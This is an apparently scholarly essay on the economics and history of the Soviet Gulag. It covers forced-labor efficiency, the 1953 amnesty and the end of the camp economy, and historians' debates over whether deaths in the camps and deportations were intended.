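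Khlevnyuk argues that prisoners made such decisions too easy. The government could send tens of thousands of people to a site without calculating whether the result would be worth the effort, and move them elsewhere when it lost interest. Paying free workers would have made officials notice the cost earlier. The argument is convincing for the White Sea Canal, where the supply of prisoners preceded the project. It is harder to prove in general because the Soviet government also wasted a great deal of free workers' labor. Conquest traces the taste for enormous projects to the first Five-Year Plan, before the camps were large. To test the argument, historians would need to compare how often civilian and police builders abandoned their work, but Khlevnyuk notes that nobody has even added up the useless construction done by prisoners.

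The state also lost whatever its prisoners would have produced at home. Between 1930 and 1932 it spent about 1,000 rubles per household on moving and settling deported peasants, but the property it took from each household was worth about 560 rubles. The state periodically had to write off the debts of their new farms. The farms they had left had been among the most productive in the country, and their destruction contributed to the famine.

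Some historians consider the camps necessary for rapid industrialization despite these losses. They point out that the state could move prisoners anywhere and that prisoners used little of the country's scarce housing and consumer goods. Khlevnyuk replies that this view relied on estimates of prisoner numbers that were far too high, including one that put prisoners at 23 percent of all workers outside farming. He calculates that forced labor made up about 7 percent of the workforce in industry, construction and transport in 1950. Its share was much larger in a few fields. Gregory estimates that prisoners were about a fifth of construction workers in 1940 and 1951, and the 1941 plan assigned the NKVD more than half of the country's nickel production. The case that prisoners were necessary is strongest in these fields, so it depends heavily on whether what they built was useful.

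### Who bears the loss when a prisoner dies

Some of the waste came from the camp chiefs' incentives. *Life in the Gulag* (Anderson and Tollison 1985) compares the chiefs with slaveholders in the American South. A slave's market price reflected what buyers expected to earn from his work over the rest of his life, so an owner who starved him destroyed his own property. A camp chief could not buy or sell prisoners, his superiors judged him by whether he met his plan, and the police replaced prisoners who died.

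A slaveholder paid the replacement cost, *R*, himself, while a camp chief paid little of it. As in the SS camps, the loss fell on the state and not on the man who decided how hard to drive the prisoners. A chief could even gain by wearing prisoners out, because he could easily get new ones but not good food, machinery or competent management.

Anderson and Tollison wanted to explain the high death rate without assuming that camp chiefs were malicious. They wrote before the archives opened and cited estimates of 7 to 12 million prisoners at a time and 40 million deaths by 1950, which are many times too high.

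The argument also fits poorly with the actual figures. Camp chiefs did not own their prisoners in either 1942 or 1952, but the annual death rate fell from more than 20 percent to less than 1 percent between those years. Food supplies explain this change much better than ownership does. Replacements were not always easy to get, either. In the second half of 1945, the NKVD estimated that its enterprises were short of 750,000 workers. Anderson and Tollison do allow for such cases, since they expected chiefs to take somewhat better care of prisoners who needed training or were expensive to replace. This fits Norilsk.

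Ownership does not reliably protect slaves either. Anderson and Tollison acknowledge that some Caribbean planters worked slaves to death, and suggest that slave markets there functioned badly. A simpler explanation is that replacements were cheap. The ownership argument explains why camp chiefs had so little reason to prevent deaths when food was short, but not how many prisoners died.

### How the threat of the camps could hold down wages

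A camp that lost money could in theory still have been worth keeping because it frightened people outside. *In the shadow of the Gulag* (Miller and Smith, 2015) analyzes this idea by adapting Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz's well-known model of unemployment, in which workers avoid shirking for fear of losing a well-paid job. In the Soviet version, they fear being sent to a camp.

In its simplest form the model assumes that a camp sentence is for life. It uses these quantities:

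- *w*, the free worker's yearly wage;
- *e*, what a year of honest effort costs him, measured in wages;
- *z*, the value to him of a year in the camp, which is what he would consume there minus the burden of the work, and can be negative;
- *r*, his discount rate, or how much less he cares about next year than about this one;
- *q*, the chance each year that his bosses catch him if he shirks.

A worker who shirks saves *e* but risks losing his job and everything it would bring him. A job for life is worth (*w* − *e*)/*r* to him, and life in the camp is worth *z*/*r*. He will work honestly if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the difference between these values, is at least as large as the effort he would save. The lowest wage that achieves this is

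*w* = *e* + *z* + *r* × *e* / *q*

Suppose *e* is 20, *r* is 10 percent and *q* is 20 percent. If *z* is 10, the state must pay each worker 40. If it makes the camp so harsh that *z* falls to −5, it can pay 25 and invest the other 15. Between 1928 and 1952 the Soviet Union averaged 67 million workers and 1.6 million prisoners, or 42 workers for each prisoner. Saving one ruble on each worker's wage would therefore cover a loss of 42 rubles on each prisoner.

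The necessary wage also depends on how well supervisors catch shirkers. If the chance of catching a shirker falls from 20 to 10 percent, the necessary wage rises from 25 to 35. Miller and Smith use this to explain why Stalin first encouraged attacks on managers and engineers and then restored their authority in 1931 and 1932.

Arresting innocent people has the opposite effect to punishing shirkers, because people have less to gain from working hard if they may be sent to a camp anyway. In the example, a 2.5 percent yearly risk of arrest for everyone raises the necessary wage from 25 to 27.5. Miller and Smith conclude that Stalin's mass arrests made no economic sense and that he ordered them because he feared for his power.

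The mechanism is plausible, but Miller and Smith do not test it. They show that each year about 0.6 percent of employed people went to prison and about a fifth of the prisoners left, which roughly accounts for the size of the camps. They do not estimate what free workers would have earned without the camps.

They also assume a harsher punishment for shirking than Soviet law usually imposed. The courts convicted almost 1.8 million people of absence or lateness in 1940, which must have frightened many others. But the penalty was at most four months in jail, and many offenders kept their jobs and lost up to a quarter of their pay. Soviet officials do not seem to have treated the camps mainly as a warning to free workers. They introduced regular wages for prisoners in 1950, although in the model any improvement in camp conditions makes free labor more expensive.

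Gregory and Harrison (2004), in *Accumulation and Labor Coercion Under Late Stalinism*, doubt that coercion increased the resources available for investment. Coercion made officials more likely to misallocate labor and capital. Subordinates protected themselves through personal connections, and Stalin's leadership took these as evidence of disloyalty and responded with more repression. Gregory and Harrison think the economy did better once Stalin's successors reduced coercion. The threat of coercion may still have kept some wages down, but for coercion to pay, those savings would have had to make up for the losses it caused.

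### Whether the police arrested people for their labor

The camps' poor results would be a failure of economic policy if the state created the camps to get workers. But if it arrested people for political reasons and then looked for work for them to do, even badly run camps might have recovered part of what the arrests cost.

The early plans support the view that the prisoners came before the plan for a camp economy. When the Politburo ordered the new camps in June 1929, it also wanted to relieve crowded prisons and spend less on prisoners' upkeep. It planned for up to 50,000 prisoners, but within months the attack on the peasants had brought in more than three times that many. In April 1930 Genrikh Yagoda, a deputy head of the OGPU, proposed replacing the camps with settlements where prisoners could live with their families and keep gardens. He would hardly have suggested this if the leadership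 had already settled on a camp economy.

Later planners repeatedly expected fewer prisoners than they got. The five-year plans they drew up during the Great Terror and after the war both assumed a decline. Many of the people the police shot during the Terror were healthy men and skilled specialists whom the NKVD's own projects badly needed. Khlevnyuk found no document in which police leaders proposed more arrests to fill a shortage of prisoners. This is strong evidence that the need for labor did not drive the arrests, because police leaders wrote about labor shortages constantly.

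Other historians put more weight on economic needs. Khlevnyuk summarizes Marcel van der Linden's view that the camps had political origins but later followed an economic logic, in which a need for workers led to more arrests. According to Ryabova, David Nordlander holds that economic needs determined what the camps of the far northeast did. Galina Ivanova thinks the Soviet state first used forced labor as punishment and later, as industry grew, for economic ends.

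Ryabova finds no consensus among Russian historians on the camps' purpose or value. Most of those she covers consider the camps inefficient, and she reached the same conclusion in her own research. A. S. Smykalin disagrees because he believes the camps achieved high production. But high production does not make a camp efficient if free workers could have produced as much with fewer people and fewer deaths. Ryabova reports wider agreement that the state valued the camps because it could assemble workers quickly wherever it wanted them.

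Khlevnyuk's case is stronger on why people were arrested, but the need for labor clearly affected what happened to them afterward. In July 1932 the Politburo told the OGPU to provide workers for exploring Norilsk, three years before the first prisoners arrived there. During the war the camp kept prisoners at work even when a decree had released them for the front. Others learned shortly before their release, with almost no explanation, that they had received a second term. In January 1945 the government freed some of Norilsk's prisoners and, in the same decision, bound them to the plant as free workers.

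## The dismantling of the Soviet camp economy after 1953

Stalin died on 5 March 1953. Within four weeks his successors had stripped the police ministry (MVD) of its mines, factories and building sites, scrapped nearly half of its construction program and decreed the release of about a million of its 2.5 million prisoners. Lavrenty Beria, now deputy head of the government under Georgy Malenkov and head of an enlarged MVD, initiated most of these decisions. In 1939 he had abolished workday credits because they let good workers leave the camps too early.

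### What police officials had already asked for

For years the ministry's leaders had wanted to give prisoners credits and wages and to turn some of them into employees. In August 1950 the minister ordered the early release of 8,000 prisoners to build railways as free workers. In February 1951 the government approved similar releases in the Pechora coal basin, around Vorkuta, to give the mines a permanent workforce. Khlevnyuk compares the trend to turning slaves into serfs. He counts 662,000 free workers in the ministry's production and construction in early 1950, or 39 percent of everyone employed there. Gregory cites 27 percent, from a staffing plan for the same year, and questions how free these workers were. One reason for the change was that the ministry needed skilled workers to run its machinery. Its building sites had 158 excavators in early 1940 and 955 at the end of 1952.

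Tikhonov's *The End of the Gulag* describes two bolder plans. In 1949 a deputy minister, V. V. Chernyshev, proposed that prisoners in the Pechora camps become special settlers after five years. They could bring their families and build houses, but would have to keep working in the coal basin. The plan never took effect. In June 1951 another deputy minister, S. S. Mamulov, who was close to Beria, proposed a similar form of exile for about 1.8 million people, some 70 percent of all prisoners. The expected benefits included relieving the state budget of 8 billion rubles a year. The net saving would have been smaller, because someone would have had to pay the exiles' wages.

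The ministry's leadership rejected Mamulov's proposal. I. Dolgikh, the head of the Gulag, objected that the change would disrupt every enterprise that used prisoners and seriously damage the economy. He said it would also free many repeat offenders, require heavy investment and mean rewriting the criminal code. He was willing to use exile as a reward for good workers, but opposed granting it to everyone convicted of a particular crime.

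The ministry's construction program outgrew its budget. The volume of construction roughly doubled between 1949 and 1952. By 1953 the projects in the ministry's plans were estimated to cost 105 billion rubles in total, and the state had allotted about 13 billion for the year. At that rate the ministry would have needed about eight years to finish them, without starting anything new.

### From March 1953 to 1960

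| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 17–18 March 1953 | On Beria's proposal, the government transfers the MVD's industry and construction to the economic ministries |
| 21 March | Beria proposes closing projects with an estimated cost of 49 billion of the 105 billion rubles |
| 27 March | The leadership issues the amnesty |
| 28 March | Camps and colonies, except the special camps, move to the Ministry of Justice |
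| January 1954 | The camps return to the MVD |
| 1954–1956 | Commissions review political cases; only those of 1956 free most of the prisoners they see |
| October 1956 | The leadership decides to replace the camps with colonies |
| January 1960 | The government abolishes the national MVD and closes the Gulag's central administration |

The March decisions largely separated guarding prisoners from employing them, two roles that the police ministry had combined. A coal mine at Vorkuta now answered to the coal ministry, and the officials guarding its prisoners had less reason to hold on to workers to meet their own output targets.

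This may help explain a disagreement in 1956 between the MVD and the KGB, the new secret police. Gregory reports in *Lenin's Brain* that the party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asked both what to do with the remaining camps. The MVD wanted conventional prisons and an end to forced labor as a major part of the economy. The KGB, which had no mines or building sites to run, wanted to keep as much of Stalin's system as possible, including forced labor.

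The government also freed the special settlers in stages, most of them between 1954 and 1956. It did not let the Volga Germans or the Crimean Tatars return to their homelands.

### Who went free and who stayed

In his note proposing the amnesty, Beria counted 2,526,402 prisoners. They included, in overlapping groups, 590,000 people serving up to five years for minor crimes, 438,000 women, 238,000 people over fifty, 198,000 who were seriously ill and more than 31,000 minors. He argued that such people were no serious threat and that long imprisonment broke up their families. The figures come from *«Холодное лето 1953 года» в Кировской области* (Юнгблюд and Машковцев, 2020), a study of the amnesty in the Kirov region, northeast of Moscow.

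The decree *Об амнистии* (Президиум Верховного Совета СССР, 1953) freed everyone with a sentence of five years or less. It also freed people convicted of economic crimes, abuses of office and some military crimes, regardless of sentence length, as well as pregnant women, mothers of children under ten, minors, men over 55, women over 50 and the incurably ill. It cut most other sentences in half, but did not apply to people serving more than five years for counterrevolutionary crimes, large thefts of state property, banditry or murder.

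The decree covered 1,203,000 prisoners, of whom 1,032,000 had left by 1 August. Tikhonov's figure of 1.5 million released within three months is hard to reconcile with these counts.

Many of the prisoners released under the amnesty were poor workers, as one would expect if the aim was to save money. But incurably ill prisoners serving ten years for anti-Soviet agitation had to stay, although they produced nothing and cost as much to feed as anyone else. An amnesty meant only to save money would have freed them among the first. They became eligible for medical release only in May 1954.

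The exclusion of healthy political prisoners is harder to interpret. Many were in the special camps, which the state had set up in 1948 for prisoners it considered especially dangerous. These camps supplied workers to Vorkuta's mines and to Norilsk, so the government had both economic and political reasons to keep holding these prisoners.

### Why the change waited for Stalin's death

Police officials had known about the camps' losses for years, so the losses alone do not explain why the reforms came when they did. Tikhonov argues that the ministry had long wanted to shed most of its prisoners and that Stalin's death gave it an excuse. He thinks such a large amnesty must have been planned earlier, because the three weeks between Stalin's death and the amnesty were too short to plan it. As evidence, he compares the people Mamulov wanted to exile in 1951 with those Beria freed. Thieves made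 up 63 percent of the first group and 61 percent of the second, and the shares for other crimes are nearly as close.

This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because both lists left out most political prisoners and violent criminals, so those remaining were bound to be largely thieves. Mamulov also meant to keep his exiles working for the ministry in remote regions, while Beria let people go home. If officials had a plan, it did not cover what happened after release. Юнгблюд and Машковцев find that neither the police nor local authorities were ready for the amnesty, and that many former prisoners had nothing to live on.

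Tikhonov is more convincing about why the ministry could not act earlier. Exiling or freeing people by category meant overriding the criminal law, which only the top leadership could do. Under Stalin, the ministry's construction kept growing while its officials complained. His government sometimes stopped a project, such as the Kuibyshev power station in 1940, but then looked for somewhere else to use the workers. In 1953 Beria cut the year's construction budget by about a quarter, from 13.3 billion rubles to 10 billion. The number of people in camps and colonies fell by 45 percent, according to a Gulag report of June 1954. Prisoners did much besides building, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but the leadership seems to have freed more people than the canceled projects alone would have made redundant.

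Khrushchev later claimed that Beria had released criminals to help him seize power. Tikhonov calls this absurd, since Beria already controlled the secret police. Some historians suggest, more plausibly, that Stalin's heirs were competing to appear as liberators. But after the other heirs arrested Beria in June 1953 and shot him in December, they kept his amnesty and went on to free most of the political prisoners he had left in the camps. Beria's ambition can explain who proposed the amnesty and perhaps how quickly, but not why his enemies continued the releases.

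The releases continued even though the amnesty was unpopular. In the Kirov region, police investigated 107 robberies in 1953, up from 39 in 1950, and hooliganism cases rose from 953 to 1,669. There were 56 murder cases in each year. *Policing post-Stalin society*, an article on the police under Khrushchev, also links the amnesty to a steep rise in recorded public order offenses across the country.

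### The uprisings in the special camps

The best-known camp uprisings began two months after the amnesty, so they cannot have caused it. Prisoners in the special camp at Norilsk stopped work in late May 1953, after guards shot several of them. Prisoners at Vorkuta followed in July, around the time they learned of Beria's arrest. In both places, thousands of men refused to work and asked to speak to officials from Moscow. They wanted a shorter working day, more letters, clothes without numbers and a review of their sentences. The officials granted some of the smaller demands, then used troops. At one Vorkuta mine on 1 August, soldiers killed about fifty strikers.

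The third uprising broke out at Kengir, in Kazakhstan, in May 1954. More than 5,000 men and women held the camp for forty days, until the army sent in tanks. Official records give a death toll in the dozens, but survivors spoke of hundreds. *Кризис ГУЛага* (Craveri 1995) reconstructs the revolt from ministry documents and oral accounts, and places it within a crisis that had been building in the camps since the war.

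That longer crisis could have influenced the decisions of March 1953. Rival criminal gangs had been killing each other in the camps for years, and strikes and riots were already disrupting production. But Beria mostly freed petty offenders and kept the political prisoners, who would soon lead the great strikes. The amnesty may even have provoked those strikes, since the political prisoners had watched thieves go home while they stayed.

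The uprisings probably had more influence on what came next. According to Gulag History's *Dissidents*, they contributed to the decision to shrink the camps further. The dates are consistent with this for Norilsk and Vorkuta, since the leadership set up commissions to review political cases in early May 1954, nine months after troops had broken the Vorkuta strike. The Kengir uprising began about two weeks after the commissions were set up, so it could at most have sped up the reviews. The number of political prisoners fell from roughly half a million at Stalin's death to a little over 100,000 at the start of 1956, so most had left before Khrushchev denounced Stalin in his "secret speech" that February. Gregory dates the political amnesty to that speech, which fits only the last part of the releases. The reviews alone do not explain the earlier releases, because the commissions of 1954 and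 1955 left more than half of the sentences they examined unchanged.

The strikes at Vorkuta and Norilsk gave prisoners leverage only because the state wanted what they produced. Leningrad burned Vorkuta's coal, and the Norilsk prisoners were building a nickel complex that the state had wanted for twenty years. The elderly and sick prisoners, whom Beria released first, had no such leverage.

### Who replaced the prisoners

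Norilsk and Vorkuta stayed open after their prisoners left, so the state had to attract free workers. It did so mainly with the northern wage supplements and long vacations that Norilsk was already offering in the 1940s. It also appealed to young people's sense of duty, and thousands of members of the Komsomol, the Communist youth organization, came to Norilsk in 1956. Many newcomers left after a few years. The government trimmed the northern benefits in 1960 but increased them in 1967 because it could not keep enough workers.

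Former prisoners were the other main source of labor. Alan Barenberg's history of Vorkuta, *Gulag Town, Company Town* (2014), shows that many of them stayed and became part of the town. They knew the work, had friends there and earned more than a collective farm would have paid them. Some had no home to return to, or could not get permission to live in a large city.

Few freed prisoners stayed where there was no such town. By 13 May 1953 the amnesty had freed 9,377 people from Vyatlag, a large logging camp in the Kirov region, and only about 850 chose to remain in the area. Some of them kept in touch with gang leaders still in the camp. Norilsk had far more former prisoners among its workers, but many of them had not been allowed to leave under Stalin, and once they could leave, the state had to compete for their labor.

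Convict labor survived on a smaller scale. In principle, prisoners were to serve their sentences in colonies near home, with workshops and schools. Hardy, in *The Gulag after Stalin*, argues that this was a serious attempt to build a humane system that reeducated criminals, led by Nikolai Dudorov, whom Khrushchev had made interior minister. *Khrushchev's Gulag*, an article on the same years, stresses how much stayed the same. Giant camps in remote regions, some of them renamed colonies, remained important until at least 1964, and prisoners' work was still the only way to pay for the penal system. Both descriptions may be accurate, because Hardy's account is mainly about what the reformers wanted, and their plans depended on the money prisoners earned.

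### Why the state could let them go

A state that loses money on its prisoners may let them die or release them. In 1953 several conditions favored release. Most Soviet prisoners had fixed sentences, so an amnesty only freed them earlier. Most could return to a family or a village. The state also owned or controlled almost every employer, so a freed carpenter still worked for it, and it no longer had to pay anyone to guard him.

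Above all, the new leaders saw nothing to gain from the amnestied prisoners' deaths and did not much fear the prisoners themselves. The amnesty decree described them as people who could return to an honest working life. The leaders kept prisoners they considered dangerous locked up, including some who could not work.

The state had dealt with surplus prisoners very differently during the Great Terror of 1937 and 1938, when the camps could not find useful work for hundreds of thousands of new arrivals. Khlevnyuk considers this lack of work an important reason why the police shot so many people in those two years. Stalin had declared them enemies from the start, so releasing them was not an option.

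## Whether mass death in Soviet camps and deportations was intended

During the Great Terror the Soviet police shot people on written orders, so nobody disputes that the leadership meant those people to die. But most deaths in Soviet custody under Stalin came from hunger, cold, disease and exhaustion, and there is no known order to cause them. Historians disagree about whether the leadership intended these deaths, partly because they define intention differently.

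### Four degrees of responsibility

When captives die in large numbers, their rulers may be responsible in any of four ways:

- *Killing as the aim.* The rulers want these people dead and would see survivors as a failure.
- *Death as an accepted cost.* The rulers want something else, such as timber or an empty borderland. They know their policy will kill people and go ahead anyway.
- *Reckless neglect.* The rulers know there is a serious risk of people dying and do little to prevent it.
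- *Failure to foresee.* The rulers do not realize that people will die, although careful officials would have.

American criminal codes often grade guilt similarly, by whether someone acted with purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. *G*, the gain from the death itself, must be positive only for rulers who aim to kill. Rulers who accept deaths as a side effect may even regret losing the workers.

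Wheatcroft (1996), in *The Scale and Nature of German and Soviet Repression and Mass Killings*, used only two categories, purposive killing and death through criminal neglect and irresponsibility, and compared the distinction to that between murder and manslaughter. He estimated that Stalin's regime purposely killed about a million people and caused some two million more deaths by neglect in camps, prisons and exile. These figures exclude famine victims who were not in custody. He put the number of people Hitler purposely killed at five million or more. Wheatcroft argued that Hitler deliberately killed more people than Stalin, although many historians then believed that Stalin had killed more. He later stressed that his comparison was social-scientific, not moral.

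Wheatcroft's scheme has no clear place for deaths that rulers foresaw but did not want, and he mostly treats them as neglect. The economist Michael Ellman objected to this kind of reasoning in a 2005 article on the Soviet famine of the early 1930s. He pointed out that criminal law generally treats people as intending a result if they were certain their actions would cause it. By that standard, a government that exports grain to buy machinery, certain that peasants will starve as a result, intends to starve them, though on the narrow view of intent it does not. Timothy Snyder makes a similar claim about Ukraine in *Who was worse, Hitler or Stalin?* in The New York Review of Books, writing that Stalin requisitioned grain knowing it would kill millions.

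Wheatcroft also seems to apply his categories unevenly. He thinks the deaths of Soviet prisoners of war in German camps were arguably purposive, and notes that the Germans did very little to keep these men alive. But the Soviet authorities did very little to keep exiles alive in many settlements either. He could have pointed instead to the German decision in autumn 1941 to starve prisoners who did not work, which has no known Soviet counterpart.

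Stalin's police deported people to unprepared places for more than a decade, which makes their later conduct much harder to excuse as neglect. A government that once sends families into a forest without food may have failed to foresee what would happen, but if it does the same thing again after reading reports of mass death, it is accepting that people will die.

### The executions of 1937 and 1938

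In July 1937 Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the NKVD, issued Order 00447 with Stalin's approval, directing the police to arrest former kulaks, criminals and "other anti-Soviet elements". The order set each region one quota of people to shoot and another of people to send to camps. Parallel orders covered people with supposed ties to Poland, Germany and other countries. The totals below come from Naimark's *Stalin's Genocides* (2010), and the percentages are calculated from them.

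| Operation | People arrested or tried | People shot | Share shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 00447, first quotas | 268,950 | 75,950 | 28% |
| Order 00447, outcome | 767,397 | 386,798 | 50% |
| Polish operation | 144,000 | 111,000 | 77% |
| All national operations, including the Polish | 350,000 | 247,000 | 71% |

Regional police chiefs asked for larger quotas and often got them. The police eventually shot five times as many people under Order 00447 as the first quotas had allowed. This order and the national operations account for more than nine-tenths of the 682,000 executions that the police recorded in political cases in 1937 and 1938. Ellman (2002), in *Soviet Repression Statistics*, estimates that repression killed between 950,000 and 1.2 million people in those years. He adds deaths in detention and an allowance for unrecorded killings to the recorded executions. For the upper figure,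 he also assumes that a quarter of the 644,000 people released from the camps died by the end of 1938.

Killing was plainly the aim of these operations, but Wheatcroft thinks "execution" describes them better than "murder", because Stalin probably believed many of the victims were guilty and insisted on paperwork. Stalin may well have believed they were guilty, but the quotas set the number of guilty people before anyone had examined a case.

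The police were supposed to shoot the people they considered most hostile and send the others to camps, even if the NKVD lost skilled workers it needed. They did not select these victims by fitness for work. Khlevnyuk notes that the leadership declared from the start that the purpose was to destroy enemies physically, not to use them as cheap labor.

Khlevnyuk and Naimark both describe a Stalin who wanted the victims of the Terror dead, but they disagree about his motive. Khlevnyuk argues that Stalin wanted to destroy a potential fifth column before a war. Naimark blames Stalin's paranoia and fear of losing power. He points out that the campaign against foreign nationalities eased in 1938 and 1939, just as war was approaching, and that the purges left the railways in chaos. These are good reasons to doubt that the Terror was sensible preparation for war, but Khlevnyuk's explanation requires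 only that Stalin believed in the danger.

Stalin also wanted to kill the Polish prisoners whom the NKVD shot in 1940, many of them at Katyn. On 5 March the Politburo approved Beria's proposal to shoot 14,700 captured officers and officials and 11,000 other prisoners from eastern Poland. The NKVD shot 21,857 of them, although it already had them in custody and many could have worked. Naimark considers Katyn one of the clearest cases of genocide in the twentieth century because Stalin was trying to cripple the Polish nation by destroying its elite.

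### Peasants in exile and the island of Nazino

It is much harder to establish what the leadership intended for the peasants it deported as kulaks in 1930 and 1931. Nobody knows how many of the half million missing from the settlements by early 1932 had died, and Wheatcroft adds that the police seem to have moved some of them into labor camps.

Naimark thinks there is a good argument that Stalin meant to wipe out the kulaks physically and not just as a class. The police deported whole families, and children inherited the kulak label. Propaganda described kulaks as vermin, and the police shot some 30,000 of them during collectivization. Doctors and settlement officials reported hunger, disease and a lack of shelter almost everywhere, yet Stalin cut funding for resettlement several times.

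Naimark also quotes a January 1932 report by Shpek, a minor official in western Siberia who had orders to set up a camp. When Shpek told a district party official, Perepelitsin, that the exiles had no clothing or shoes, Perepelitsin said they all had to be dead by spring and needed only enough clothing to cut a little wood first. Shpek refused to set up the camp. His report suggests that at least one local official thought killing was the aim. But it does not show that Perepelitsin had heard this from Moscow, and Shpek had obviously not understood his own orders that way.

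In *The Unknown Gulag* (2007), her study of the settlements, Lynne Viola gives more weight to bad planning. The government wanted the deportees to open up the north and supply timber, and it worked out many of the details after the deportations had begun. Under the plan, the settlements were to have houses, rations and tools, and peasants who worked well could regain their civil rights. Viola calls the plan "a penal Utopia for isolating and reforging social enemies" (quoted in Naimark). In practice, she writes, it became a shoddily built system of forced labor.

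The later death rates support Viola. By Wheatcroft's figures, exiles died at about four times the civilian rate during the famine of 1932 and 1933, but at a normal rate by 1937. The police still controlled these people and could have let them starve. Naimark can reply that Order 00447 named former kulaks among its main targets in 1937, and that the attacks on them came in waves. This is a strong argument about 1937, but it does not show what Stalin wanted in 1930.

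Bad planning is also a weaker excuse for later deportations, because officials had already investigated a disaster in 1933. That May, the police shipped between 6,600 and 6,800 people down the Ob river from Tomsk to the island of Nazino. They had classified most of them as "declassed" or "socially harmful", terms that covered vagrants, petty criminals and people without the right papers. The island had no shelter and almost no food, and the prisoners could not escape. Some turned to cannibalism. Barely 2,200 people survived, according to Nicolas Werth's *Cannibal Island*, on which Naimark draws. A local party worker wrote to Stalin, an official commission confirmed his account, and several of the men responsible received short prison terms.

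The deaths at Nazino seem to have resulted from reckless neglect by the officials who organized the transport, since they gained nothing from the deaths of people they were supposed to settle. But the leaders in Moscow had been receiving reports of exiles without food or shelter for three years, and they kept sending people before anyone was ready to receive them. They may not have foreseen cannibalism on an island in the Ob, but they had strong reason to expect mass death somewhere.

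A high death rate alone is weak evidence of intent to kill. In April 1945 the NKVD put 983 captured civilians, most of them Germans, in a camp at Virandozero in Karelia. Within four and a half months, 342 had died. At that rate almost all of them would have died within a year. The prisoners had arrived weak and caught typhus, and the commandant, Viktor Solovyanov, was stealing from the camp. A court later sentenced him to ten years for how he had run it. Wheatcroft sees a resemblance to Auschwitz, but it is limited to the speed at which people died, because nobody seems to have ordered Solovyanov to kill them.

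His conviction is only modest evidence that the Soviet authorities cared about prisoners' lives. An SS court had Karl Koch, a former commandant of Buchenwald, shot for corruption and murder in 1945, even though the SS did not value the lives of the prisoners in his camp.

### The camps in 1942 and 1943

The Gulag's death rate peaked in 1942 and 1943, when Germany had occupied much of the best Soviet farmland and free citizens were starving too. The food shortage can explain why prisoners went hungry even if no one intended to kill them, but it does not explain why they died at a much higher rate than free citizens.

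Wheatcroft compared the death rates of prisoners with those of civilians of the same age and sex. Prisoners normally died at four or five times the civilian rate, but in 1933, 1938, 1942 and 1943 the ratio exceeded ten. If hunger had affected everyone equally, the ratio should have stayed level or fallen. Wheatcroft estimated the civilian rates from prewar mortality tables, so his wartime ratios are rough. Still, a gap this large suggests that the state gave prisoners very low priority for food.

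The government also kept prisoners in the camps after they had completed their sentences. Ellman cites a directive of 29 April 1942 in which Beria and the chief procurator, Viktor Bochkov, stopped releases until the end of the war. They made exceptions for complete invalids, people unfit for work, the elderly and women with children, but only if the camps could not possibly use them. Healthy prisoners therefore had to stay in places where many of them would starve.

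The Soviet leadership kept prisoners in the camps because it wanted their labor. It also sent about 975,000 prisoners to the army during the war, many to penal units with very heavy casualties. Beria had no reason to want the workers in his mines dead, but he knew from the camps' reports that they were dying, and he accepted their deaths rather than let them leave. The government could not have fed everyone properly in 1942, but it could have freed more prisoners, who could then have grown potatoes, bartered or moved in with relatives, as people did in occupied Kyiv and Kharkiv.

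### The deportations of 1944

On the night of 23 February 1944, NKVD troops began rounding up the Chechens and Ingush, two related peoples of the northern Caucasus whom Stalin accused of helping the Germans. Within days they had put 496,460 people on trains to Kazakhstan and Kirghizia (now Kyrgyzstan). They took party members and decorated soldiers as well as shepherds and oil workers. Beria reported to Stalin that he had carried out the operation "according to your orders". In May the NKVD deported some 190,000 Crimean Tatars to Central Asia and the Urals.

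About 10,000 Chechens and Ingush died during deportation, and guards left bodies beside the tracks. According to NKVD figures, 20 to 25 percent of the two peoples died in their first four years of exile, or roughly 5 to 7 percent a year. Chechen and Ingush historians put the loss at up to 40 percent. For the Crimean Tatars, Naimark gives 70,000 to 90,000 deaths in transit and the first years of exile, which would be 37 to 47 percent. Police records suggest that about a fifth of everyone deported from Crimea had died by 1948.

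The leadership could not plausibly claim not to have foreseen these deaths. In 1937 it had deported 175,000 Koreans from the Soviet Far East. About 4,000 of them waited on a train at Kustanai, in Kazakhstan, for at least a week before local officials did anything for them, and the settlements lacked food, fuel and building materials. The Chechens and Ingush faced the same shortages seven years later. By then the police could round up nearly half a million people and load them onto trains with military precision, but they had prepared hardly anything for their arrival.

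Stalin aimed to remove the deported peoples from their land for good and accepted that a great many of them would die, but the surviving orders do not read like plans to kill them. The decree he signed in May 1944 on the Crimean Tatars called for a doctor and two nurses on each train and for hot food along the way, though NKVD medical staff complained that such provisions were missing. If Stalin had wanted all the deportees dead, he would hardly have settled them in villages and on farms, where most survived.

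Naimark argues that the deportation of the Chechens and Ingush was at least attempted cultural genocide, because Stalin scattered them among the Kazakhs so that they would cease to exist as nations. The United Nations convention of 1948 defines genocide as acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "in whole or in part", including imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically. It is difficult to determine whether Stalin chose the conditions in Kazakhstan for that purpose or did not care enough to improve them.

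Naimark also wants the term "genocide" to cover social and political groups such as kulaks. He notes that early drafts of the Genocide Convention included such groups and that the Soviet Union helped get them removed. This is a reasonable argument about whom the law should protect, but it does not help establish whether Stalin wanted the members of a particular group dead.

### What the comparison with German camps can rule out

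Even the Kolyma camps do not fit the description of the Gulag as an "Auschwitz without ovens", which some Western writers used before the archives opened (Nakonechnyi 2020). These writers thought that the police deliberately worked prisoners to death and that almost nobody left alive. Robert Conquest once estimated that three million people had died at Kolyma, at about 25 percent a year. Two Russian historians with access to the regional archives later counted 175,000 to 250,000 deaths among 700,000 to 750,000 prisoners over the camps' whole existence, which Wheatcroft converts to roughly 3 to 6 percent a year. About 1.1 million of the 1.3 million people the Germans brought to Auschwitz died there, most of them within hours of arriving.

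Soviet prisoners' sentences also usually ended. The records show 5.4 million releases from the Gulag between 1934 and 1952, while ordinary release from the German concentration camps was rare. The Soviet figure includes medical releases, but Ellman shows that these were rare at times. Of 54,000 prisoners released in the first quarter of 1940, two-thirds had completed their sentences and only three left because of illness. In April 1937 Yezhov reported that more than 60,000 people a month were leaving the camps and other places of detention, and asked for a program to find them work.

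Steven Barnes builds on such releases in *Death and Redemption* (2011), a history centered on the camps around Karaganda in Kazakhstan. He argues that the Gulag's purpose was to separate prisoners who could return to Soviet society from those who could not, and that the second group might well die there. The camps ran political classes and newspapers and kept records of each prisoner's conduct, which would have been pointless if officials had expected everyone to die. Barnes adds that the Soviet state could have built extermination camps if it had wanted to. The main difficulty with his account is that food and health often decided who survived, whatever officials thought of a prisoner's character. The 1942 ban also kept people in the camps after the state had no legal right to hold them.

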